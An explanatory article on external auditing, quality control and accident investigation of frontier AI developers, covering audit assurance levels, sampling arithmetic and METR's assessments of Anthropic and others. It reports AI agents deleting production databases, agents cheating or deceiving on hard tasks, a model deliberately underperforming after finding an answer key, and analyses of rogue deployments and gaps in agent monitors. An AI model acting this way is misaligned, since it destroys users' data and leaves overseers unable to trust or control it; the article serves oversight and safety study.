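# External auditing, quality control and accident investigation for AI developers

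## What do auditors, quality-control bodies and accident investigators do?

AI developers are companies that build AI models and offer them as products or services. External oversight means checks on these companies by bodies they do not control. Auditors examine whether a developer's safety claims are true and whether its practices meet a stated standard. Quality-control bodies continually hold its releases and routine work to a standard. Accident investigators try to find out why something went wrong. Aviation, medicine and food production have had such bodies for decades, but AI companies mostly have not. The current debate centers on companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

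*Algorithmic Transparency & Accountability* (2017), a set of lecture slides, divided independent oversight of algorithms by timing into planning oversight, continuous monitoring and retrospective analysis. Its example of retrospective analysis was the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the US. Auditing does not fit neatly into the planning category, since auditors come back after launch, but the rest of the scheme still works well.

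### The three functions

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gives the usual definition of an audit in *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026). An auditor gathers objective evidence through a systematic, independent and documented process, then judges how far it meets a set of requirements called the "audit criteria". These can come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the company's own policy. The auditor records conformity or nonconformity with each requirement, so an audit is only as demanding as its criteria. ISO also tells auditors to work from samples because time and money are limited, so an audit that finds no nonconformity may still have missed faults outside the sample.

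*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI auditors verify specific claims, such as how much computing power went into training a model, and judge the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public material. It grades audits in four AI Assurance Levels, which depend largely on that access. An audit covers more than an evaluation, which in AI usually means a test of what a model can do or tends to do. A model might pass every such test while its developer ignores its own release rules, and an auditor would have to read internal records to notice.

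The American Society for Quality describes quality control as the inspection side of quality management; quality assurance concerns how people carry out the process. A bottling plant tests each batch, and the equivalent of a batch at an AI company is a new version of the model or a change to the software around it. These changes come quickly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They also found that outside assessments of AI, as of December 2025, were one-off, so quality control is probably the least developed of the three functions outside the developers themselves.

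Annex 13, the international rulebook for air accidents, defines an investigation as a process "conducted for the purpose of accident prevention", in the text reproduced by BAAI, Malta's air accident bureau. Under a British legal order, prevention is the sole objective, and investigators do not apportion blame or liability. Courts and regulators can still do so separately.

One practical reason for keeping these jobs apart is that staff may well speak more freely to an investigator who cannot punish their company than to an auditor, whose findings can lead it to lose a certificate or a contract. People who expect a fine do not volunteer what they know. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and concluded that systems built for both learning and accountability are rare, because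 the two goals lead to conflicting design choices.

| Function | When it acts | Question | Powers it needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | At intervals, and around major releases or changes | Are the developer's claims true, and do its practices meet the stated standard? | Access to confidential records, systems and staff | Findings against each requirement, and an overall conclusion |
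| Quality control | Continuously, with every release and routine process | Does this version or process meet the set standard? | Access to each release and to live performance data; authority to hold a release | Pass or fail records, and demands for corrective action |
| Accident investigation | After a harmful event or a serious near miss | What happened, why, and what would prevent a repeat? | Prompt notice; legal power to obtain evidence from every firm involved | An account of the causes, and safety recommendations |

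A corrective action is a change that fixes a fault which one of these checks has turned up.

### Incidents and near misses

Writers on AI disagree about what counts as an incident. Wei and Heim include both events that caused harm and events that could have but did not. *Name it to tame it*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, defines an "incident" as an event that caused harm and a "hazard" as one that could plausibly lead to harm. A workable compromise is to call an event an incident if an AI system caused harm or broke a safety limit, and a near miss if it could have caused serious harm but did not. Some events are both. For example, an agent that exceeds its permissions without doing any damage has broken a safety limit and may also have come close to causing serious harm.

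Luck often determines whether a dangerous event becomes an accident. In July 2017 a Boeing 737 took off from Belfast with its engines at 60% of their maximum rated thrust, because the flight computer had an outside temperature of −52°C instead of the actual 16°C. The aircraft hit a runway light 29 meters past the end of the runway and flew on to Corfu undamaged. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) judged that an engine failure at the wrong moment could have been catastrophic (*30 years of investigating Serious Incidents*, 2025). It treated the flight as a "serious incident", which by the international definition differs from an accident "only in the result", and made six safety recommendations.

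Over the twenty years to mid-2023, the AAIB carried out field investigations of 279 incidents and serious incidents in commercial aviation and emergency services, and of 126 accidents. Safety recommendations resulted from 116 of the incident investigations (42%) and 65 of the accident investigations (52%). Near misses are still worth investigating because they are more common and easier to study. The aircraft is in one piece, the crew can explain what they did, and investigators face less outside pressure.

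### First, second and third parties

Auditors classify audits by who does them and for whom. An organization does a first-party audit of itself, a customer or someone else with an interest in the organization does a second-party audit, and an independent body such as a certifier or regulator does a third-party audit. The audit's purpose matters more than who employs the auditor, so an outside consultant who audits a company on that company's behalf is still doing a first-party audit, as ANSI, the American standards institute, explains. A hospital that inspects an AI supplier's records before signing a contract is doing a second-party audit. A certifier that checks a developer against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organization, is a third party, and may itself need accreditation, which is formal recognition that it is competent and independent. Quality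 control and accident investigation can be classified the same way. Developers usually do the first-party version of both, inspecting their own releases and investigating their own accidents.

For some years first-party audits looked like the more promising route for AI. Outside researchers had embarrassed the industry, notably by showing that facial analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. But outsiders generally examined a model after launch and could see only its outputs, because training data and intermediate versions were kept as trade secrets. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) responded by proposing a procedure for internal algorithmic audits called SMACTR (scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection). A dedicated team of employees would follow a product through development, document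 each stage, and could advise abandoning the product before release. Eight of the paper's nine authors worked at Google. The procedure borrowed from aerospace and medical devices, and the paper distinguished it from ordinary quality assurance because a system can be technically reliable and still fail the ethical standards its maker has declared.

Raji and colleagues presented internal audits as a complement to external ones, because third parties could later use the documents. Their design solved the access problem by using insiders, but insiders report to the company they are auditing.

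### What the developer does anyway

Outside checks sit on top of work that a developer has to do in any case. The ordinary duties are these:

- Testing before release, including evaluations of dangerous abilities and of everyday failures such as false medical information or faulty code.
- Keeping a safety framework: published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models, which the developer then has to follow.
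- Security, which covers theft of or tampering with the model itself as well as research and customer data.
- Monitoring after release. Abilities can turn up that nobody saw in testing, and customers put models to uses that nobody tested.
- Incident response: stopping the harm, restoring service, preserving the records, working out what happened and fixing it.
- Handling user reports, through a channel that people can find and that somebody reads. China has required such a channel from generative AI services since 2023, as Wei and Heim note.

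Brundage and colleagues compared the policies of several large AI developers and found that they fully covered information security but only partly covered misuse, unintended behavior, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

### One fault, three sets of questions

Suppose a chain of veterinary clinics uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself with software tools, to merge duplicate entries in its files. The agent deletes the records of every animal the clinics treat. The developer had promised in its documentation that the agent would ask a person before permanently deleting anything.

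This example is invented, but it resembles reported incidents. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit had wiped a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze on changes. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, according to its founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, reports a 30-hour outage and classifies the event as an incident because customers lost records and reservations.

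An auditor who visited the clinics' supplier in March would first check whether the promise was true. She would ask for the test results behind it, pick a sample of past releases, and check that someone had run the tests on the versions customers actually received. She would then ask whether the company's safety framework treats irreversible actions as a risk, who can stop a release, and whether anyone has ever done so. Brundage and colleagues list the permanent deletion of critical files among the risks an audit should cover. Even if she found everything in order, the clinics could still lose their records in June because the developer changed the agent's software in May.

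A quality-control body would examine the May change. It would want the developer to run the same deletion tasks on every new version and hold back any version that fails. If a new version completed 1,000 trials without an unapproved deletion, the result would show only that the true failure rate is below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, and only if the trials resemble real use. An agent that handles 100,000 such tasks a day could still fail up to 300 times a day, so the inspectors would also check live data and complaints. If two other customers had reported small unexplained deletions in the preceding weeks, the inspectors would ask what happened to those reports.

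The investigator starts from the loss and works backward. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes an insurance system for AI agents, has the investigator collect the logs, then reconstruct the agent's inputs, outputs and intermediate decisions, and then look for root causes. A root cause is an underlying condition without which the incident would not have happened, and there is usually more than one. Here the developer might have shipped the May change without repeating its tests, the clinics might have given the agent more access than the task required, and the hosting company might have kept the backups within the agent's reach. The investigator would address recommendations to all of them. The PocketOS deletion involved four firms (the customer, the maker of the coding tool, the developer of the underlying model and the cloud host), and the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach of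 2026 also involved more than one company.

An investigation depends heavily on whether the records still exist, so *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what developers and the businesses that deploy agents should retain and give investigators on request. Investigators have to check a model's explanation of its own conduct against the logs, because that explanation is just more generated text. Press coverage of both real deletions nevertheless emphasized the agent's "confession" afterward. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* considers it impractical for now to examine the model's internals, because researchers disagree about how reliable the available tools are and developers guard the necessary access as a trade secret.

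If the clinics had kept a separate copy of their files, they would have lost only an afternoon. The root cause at the developer would have been the same, but quite possibly nobody outside the two companies would have heard about it.

### Why outsiders at all

One reason to use outside assessors, even though a developer knows its own systems best, is that the developer has a conflict of interest. The company that judges whether a model is safe enough also wants to release it before its rivals release theirs. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early, and they cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a case where self-certification went too far. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organizations that assess AI systems and would gain from more demand for audits. Still, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party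 AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) also expects outsiders to reduce conflicts of interest and bring in wider expertise.

Publishing everything and letting the public judge would not work well, because some of the evidence would help attackers, such as the details of safeguards or of how someone might misuse a model to build a weapon. Some of it is also commercially sensitive, and much of it means little to a reader without training. Financial auditors handle the same problem by reading a company's confidential books and publishing a conclusion. The public still has to trust the auditor, but that is a more manageable problem.

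These bodies can also help developers learn from each other's faults. A developer that finds a dangerous fault has good reason to fix it but little reason to tell competitors, who would benefit while it took the embarrassment. A body that works across several companies can spot faults that recur among them. Public databases of AI incidents already do some of this, but Wei and Heim find that the databases lack buy-in from industry and often lack the details needed to learn from an event. For comparison, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the US aviation regulator's systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft.

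This work helps only if outsiders can measure what matters. The Center for Democracy and Technology calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to, and sees little agreement on which risks are important. An auditor without good evaluations adds little beyond formal approval. If only careful developers volunteer for audits, they also bear the expense while careless ones carry on as before. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is one reason they want nearly every frontier developer to take part.

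## What does an audit of an AI developer examine?

Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor should examine the whole company, because the model on sale accounts for only part of the risk. Their scope includes models that only the developer's own staff use, information security, and how managers decide that a model is safe enough to release. A single audit may cover less, but then the auditor has to state in the report what was left out and why.

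An auditor can be right about the system she examined and still wrong about the company, a mistake that Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A developer runs many models at once: the public product, older versions, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions. It may control the public product well but not an internal tool. The version the auditor tests may also differ from the one customers use if someone has since loosened a filter or connected a new tool. Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together, so a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm within a longer automated task. And a company may defend its public service well but leave its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, exposed on internal servers. A thief who copied them could run the model without the safeguards the auditor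 tested.

Auditors examine a developer's computing hardware and how it is used. Large training runs need a great deal of computing power, so a developer that cannot account for its use of that power may have lost track of its own work or be hiding a model. Auditors also examine governance, meaning who decides what and under which pressures, to judge how far to trust everything else they are shown. For example, a risk assessment deserves less trust if its author's bonus depended on the release date.

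Brundage and colleagues limit the audit to harms that follow directly from something the company did or failed to do. They sort these into misuse, unintended behavior, security failures and social harms. They exclude slower changes, such as the loss of skills as people hand analysis over to AI. They compared the four groups with the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection. The groups covered every entry except those about other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and those without very significant harm. This is a weak test of completeness because the database cannot contain harms that have not happened yet or that a developer kept secret.

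### The standard and the access agreement

The audit criteria and a contract come next. At a hypothetical developer, engineers use AI agents to write and run code inside the company. The developer promises in its safety framework that a monitoring system reviews every agent run and that a person looks at any run the system flags. The auditor has to turn this promise into something she can check. For example, she has to decide whether it covers a run that crashed in its first second, and whether it covers agents that contractors use.

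If the auditor settles these points, along with her measures and pass mark, in writing before she sees any results, neither side can change them later. Scientists call this pre-registration, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it for audits. They also want auditors to choose their own methods and to widen the scope if they find something unexpected.

The contract governs access and has to protect the developer's confidential material. Companies considering a merger handle a similar problem by letting a small, separate team read the sensitive files. An AI auditor could likewise work on the developer's premises or on a monitored laptop. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried PySyft, software that lets an evaluator run tests while both sides keep their secrets, but so far only on small systems not in commercial use.

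Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret from the developer. Otherwise the developer could train its next model on them, and the model would pass without being any safer. Auditors can plant distinctive marker text in their test sets, which may let them detect later whether a model was trained on those sets. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor count the refusal against it, as auditors in other fields already do.

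An auditor's access to a model can be black-box, gray-box or white-box. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read the outputs. White-box access includes the weights and the model's internal computations, and gray-box access falls in between. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organizations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators who work inside a developer have the same access as the developer's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff, with exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties.

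### Four levels of assurance

The four AI Assurance Levels reflect how much an auditor can see for herself rather than take on trust. Each level includes the access of the levels before it. The costs below are rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with its written reasoning; power to switch some safeguards off; an organization chart and written statements from the company | Private tests for dangerous abilities; a limited search for ways around safeguards; interviews with key staff |
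| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months; about $1 million or more | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of logs; records of computing power, release decisions and past incidents; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the developer's own tests; heavier attacks on safeguards; checking that the audited model is the one in use |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous automated monitoring; study of the models' internal workings; review of major decisions as the company makes them |
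| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Logs that reveal tampering; hardware and buildings, at short notice | Several independent teams; physical tests of hardware; unannounced inspections; attacks on the verification system itself |

At AAL-1, the auditor can report that she found no glaring problem in one system. For example, she might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. She would probably miss an ability that takes skill to draw out, and she would have no good way to find out whether staff ignore the written procedures. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other professions would not call such a brief engagement an audit.

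At AAL-2, the auditor bases her conclusions mainly on evidence she has gathered herself. She can catch sloppy safety work, cherry-picked test results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas she samples. She still assumes that those areas are typical of the rest and that nobody is actively deceiving her.

An AAL-3 auditor could detect most concealment, including a large undisclosed training run. The auditor's conclusions would still depend on the monitoring equipment working as intended, so a very skeptical outsider would not rely on them where the stakes were highest. AAL-4 is meant for such outsiders and is modeled on arms-control verification, in which each side expects the other to cheat if it can. It could be used for an agreement on AI safety between the US and China. Even at AAL-4, a completely new method of evasion could succeed.

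Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI because assessors can already provide it. They count the nonprofit evaluator METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first examples. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might mean any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. These companies are likely to create the most dangerous systems first, so errors in their audits would do more harm. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year if developers and auditors invested in common methods and in protecting trade secrets. They expected AAL-3 in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 at the soonest, with much less certainty.

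This is a sensible order of work, but audits at the two recommended levels are much better at finding mistakes than deception. An AAL-2 report would therefore give only limited reassurance to a buyer or regulator who suspects a developer of lying.

### Collecting evidence and testing claims

Once auditors have access, they collect documents, interview staff and run tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives few details of the interviews, but *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers tools for them, including a table of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life and a set of questions to check whether each person did their part. Auditors then use a rubric to grade both the process and the quality of the results. Even short interviews can reveal problems that a model evaluation would miss, such as the head of research and the head of safety each believing that the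 other approves releases.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, gives the most practical guidance on examining the tests themselves in its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The simplest check is to run the developer's test again. Assessors rarely have time to repeat everything, so they concentrate on results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a limit. Repetition can turn up programming errors, biased scoring, and models whose answers change with small differences in wording. But models do not give the same output every time, and an exact repeat may require software that the developer cannot safely share.

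A test can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. The Forum's example is an exam about pathogens, which might show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or only that it knows general microbiology. A reviewer can spot such a flaw by reading the test design, without running anything. She can then check whether the evidence supports each step of the developer's argument from results to conclusion.

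Brundage and colleagues add checks for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Auditors also need to test a version of the model without safeguards, to see how much harm could result if the safeguards failed.

### How many agent runs should the auditor check?

Suppose the developer gives the auditor a log of 2 million agent runs. The auditor cannot read them all, so she checks a random sample to see whether the monitor reviewed each run. If a share *p* of the logged runs escaped review, the chance that *n* randomly chosen runs were all reviewed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. She wants that chance to be at most 5% if 1 run in 100 escaped review, so 0.99ⁿ must be at most 0.05. The smallest sample that achieves this is 299 runs. If all 299 were reviewed, she can state with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 logged runs escaped review.

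That could still be as many as 20,000 runs, which is 1% of 2 million. To bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000, or 200 runs, she needs a sample of about 30,000, the size at which 0.9999ⁿ falls to 0.05. At ten minutes per run, the smaller sample takes about 50 hours and the larger one about 5,000, or two and a half years of one person's work. She also can't draw her conclusion if she finds even one failure. To allow for one, she would have to plan for 473 runs from the start instead of 299.

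The rate within a small group of runs may matter more than the overall rate. If only 1% of the runs had permission to change live systems, a sample of 299 would contain about three of them, so the auditor would need a separate sample of those runs to learn anything useful about them.

This arithmetic covers only logged runs. Suppose one research team made another 100,000 agent runs through a tool that has no monitor and writes nothing to the log. The true share of runs that escaped review would then be nearly 5%, but the auditor would find no failures even if she read all 2 million log entries, because the missing runs are not among them. She should also expect failures most among unlogged runs, since a tool that bypasses the log may well bypass the monitor too.

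Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem and treat it as one of the main obstacles to the higher assurance levels. One remedy is to compare the log with the total computing power the company used. If the unlogged runs were of average size, they would account for about 5% of the power the agents used, so the auditor would notice the gap only if the records had a smaller margin of error than that. A simpler remedy is to offer a reward to employees who report omissions, since someone on the research team knows about the other tool.

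### From the draft to the follow-up

The auditor then shows the developer a draft. Brundage and colleagues would let the developer correct factual errors, supply missing evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions, but only at set points, so that it cannot bargain over the result. For example, the developer might object that two runs the auditor marked as unreviewed were tests of the monitor itself. The auditor would ask for proof, then either correct the draft or keep the finding and record the objection. If they still disagree, an arbitrator can decide.

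The developer may also fix faults before the audit report is published. This improves safety, but a company with a clean report could then have been in much worse shape two months earlier. Readers would learn more about how the company normally works from a report that lists the faults the auditor first found, along with the fixes.

A finished audit report states the scope, the assurance level, the conclusions and any reservations, the reasoning, and recommendations. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full version to the board, the relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. The public would get a summary, which the company could write itself if the auditor attests that it is fair. The AI Evaluator Forum letter calls for the release of both findings and evidence, with only temporary redactions to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.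 This would leave the developer less control, though it could still redact a good deal by claiming that the material is intellectual property.

After publication, someone still has to check that the developer took the corrective actions it agreed to. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, has argued that outside testing alone will not make frontier models safe. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports her case for audits with consequences.

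An audit's conclusion also needs an expiry condition. Brundage and colleagues propose tying each conclusion to a particular model version and set of safeguards, and withdrawing or downgrading it when either changes materially. They admit that there is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

### A narrower role for outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum describes a smaller role for outside assessors, who complement a developer's internal safety processes rather than replace them. They can confirm the developer's work, test its claims with their own methods, or supply expertise or staff the developer lacks. The Forum's report covers severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and the safeguards against them. It expressly excludes broader auditing and regulatory compliance.

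Like the Forum, Brundage and colleagues think that audits should complement internal work, but the two disagree over who sets the questions. The Forum describes assessments that a developer arranges when it expects them to be useful, at a depth it considers appropriate. Fair arguments for this are that internal teams know their systems best, that few outside organizations can do the work well, and that every repeated test takes time and computing power.

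The Forum suggests that a light check may be enough for a model that is far from a dangerous threshold, but developers usually measure that distance with their own tests. If those tests wrongly show that the model is far from the threshold, the developer will order a light check when a thorough one is needed. An assessor who only provides extra labor may be helpful, but isn't verifying anything.

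The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) sets eight conditions for third-party assessment to be effective. CDT argues in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, that a badly designed system could overlook the most consequential sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than it protects the public. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow in scope to make much difference to what employers did.

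The AI Evaluator Forum letter, which Bogen signed in a personal capacity, contains terms that would make a narrow assessment harder to arrange. Each developer would admit several evaluation organizations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree with each other or with its staff. Evaluators could speak directly to the board. The developer could not retaliate against them for unflattering findings, and their funding would have to continue despite such findings. These terms would not guarantee that anyone asks the right question, but several evaluators are less likely to all miss it.

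### Can anyone audit without an agreed standard?

Brundage and colleagues concede that no set of audit criteria for frontier AI is both universally accepted and detailed enough. The Frontier Model Forum notes that without technical standards for evaluations, results from different assessors are hard to compare. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) described AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Laws do not supply the missing criteria, since most require a developer to have a safety policy without specifying how strict it must be. A critic could fairly conclude that audits now would give companies credibility without measuring much.

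Where standards are missing, auditors can begin with the developer's own claims. If a developer says its monitor reviewed every agent run, an auditor can check that without an international standard. Such yes-or-no questions also suit an auditor who could be liable for a wrong answer. *Independent Evaluations*, from the US government agency NTIA, cites one commenter's advice that in this situation AI audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. NTIA itself considers it critical that auditors disclose their scope and methods when there are no standards, because readers cannot otherwise compare audits.

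Checking a developer's claims is a good first step and would catch broken promises, but it does much less about a developer that promises little. A company whose framework commits it only to "consider" the risks of its agents would pass easily, while one that promised to review every run could fail over a handful of exceptions. If audits only checked claims, companies would soon learn to write vaguer frameworks. Auditors can discourage this by reporting when a claim is too vague to test. Brundage and colleagues also see a need for transparency rules that require developers to state significant claims.

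Some standards exist for how auditors work. AEF-1, an early standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations but does not specify how safe a model has to be. Several evaluators have begun to use it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects, among other things, that the standard's check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs and pending job offers.

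Brundage and colleagues mention, without endorsing, a proposal for governments to set a level of risk that developers must stay below and for private bodies to work out efficient ways of doing so. Auditors would then have a limit to check against, provided that someone could measure the risk well enough.

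## What have outside assessments of AI developers found?

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization within a government department, have done the closest things so far to real audits of frontier developers. METR began in October 2025 by reviewing a single document, Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. A year later, METR staff were spending weeks inside the company. Developers took part voluntarily and kept a say in what METR could publish.

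### Four companies at once

In May 2026, METR published its Frontier Risk Report, which assessed whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment" inside Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The four companies let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information, such as how their staff use agents. METR looked at each company as a whole, whereas most earlier assessments had looked at one model around the time of its launch.

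METR first assessed what the agents could do, using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks and the companies' accounts of their own use. When progress was easy to check, as in rebuilding a program, agents finished projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), an account by a career-advice nonprofit, gives an example of these weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.7 was given $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as possible, and it made nothing in four runs.

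To assess whether agents would try anything harmful, METR then collected 44 documented incidents from the companies' published reports, the companies' private disclosures, and cheating in its own tests. It scored each incident on how far the agent had knowingly overstepped its task and how much it had done to avoid detection. METR found that on hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped to finish the job or appear to have finished it. When one programming task was hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. Another model got access to the answer key for its task and handed in a deliberately worse answer, reasoning that a perfect score might reveal that it had the key. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios where an agent had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

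The 44 incidents are good evidence of what agents sometimes do, but they don't reliably indicate how often agents do it. Nobody has counted the runs without incidents, and METR could see only the private incidents that the companies had noticed and chosen to share.

Testers from METR found previously unknown weaknesses in the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and, later in the year, OpenAI. The tester at Anthropic still expected the company to catch a misbehaving model within days, or weeks at most, because the model would have to take so many actions to achieve anything. The models were also bad at planning. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's best internal models scored near chance when METR asked them to distinguish 16 workable plans for defeating the monitoring from 16 unworkable ones.

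METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

This conclusion covers all four companies, but only Anthropic had let a tester work inside its systems by then. For the other three, METR relied much more on the companies' own accounts of their monitoring, so its judgment of their safeguards deserves less confidence.

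According to the launch thread reproduced in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each of the four participating companies, and each could then approve which non-public evidence went into the public version. Readers therefore may not see all the evidence behind METR's conclusions. The companies could not exclude information they had already published, including the incidents in their own documents. METR plans to repeat the exercise with any company that agrees.

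### Reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports

Anthropic regularly publishes a report on the severe risks from its models, and METR has reviewed parts of it. In May 2026, METR (2026) said that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (the use of AI to develop better AI). Anthropic had relied on a survey of its staff, and METR objected to the sample size, the wording and the coarseness of the questions. METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI might greatly speed up the research before fully automating it.

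In its 186-page August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues for the rating with a chain of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the expected harm from their known misalignment is low.

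METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out in October. The reviewers call their review "relatively lightweight" and say that they worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but kept their conclusions.

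Reviewers who work this way can find a gap in an argument, but they can't easily find a false premise. If Anthropic's tests had missed a covert ability, the reviewers would have read the same reassuring results in the report. They had less access than an auditor at AAL-1, the lowest AI Assurance Level, who can at least test the model and interview staff. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms in future, because Anthropic had since announced that it would give independent evaluators more access.

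### How much is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

METR conducted its most detailed study inside a single developer from August 12 to October 29, 2026, when it examined how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

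METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence for this estimate relies heavily on an Anthropic index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends heavily on the method. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for why including other developers lowered the figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make some of the acceleration an artifact. Other developers may also tune their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make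 the lower figure misleading.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain. Most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the doubling may not hold for messier work.

#### Where METR and Anthropic disagreed

The factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety framework. As Cotra (2026) summarizes the rule in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

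In its public August report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could compare this with the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

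The public wording, though not false, gave outsiders a firmer answer than the company had reached internally on the one number that its own rules made important. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so nobody could say with confidence which side of the threshold the true figure was on.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra went further and read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. That week Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold because of what it expected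 from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could state that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. METR says that it freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it did this to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

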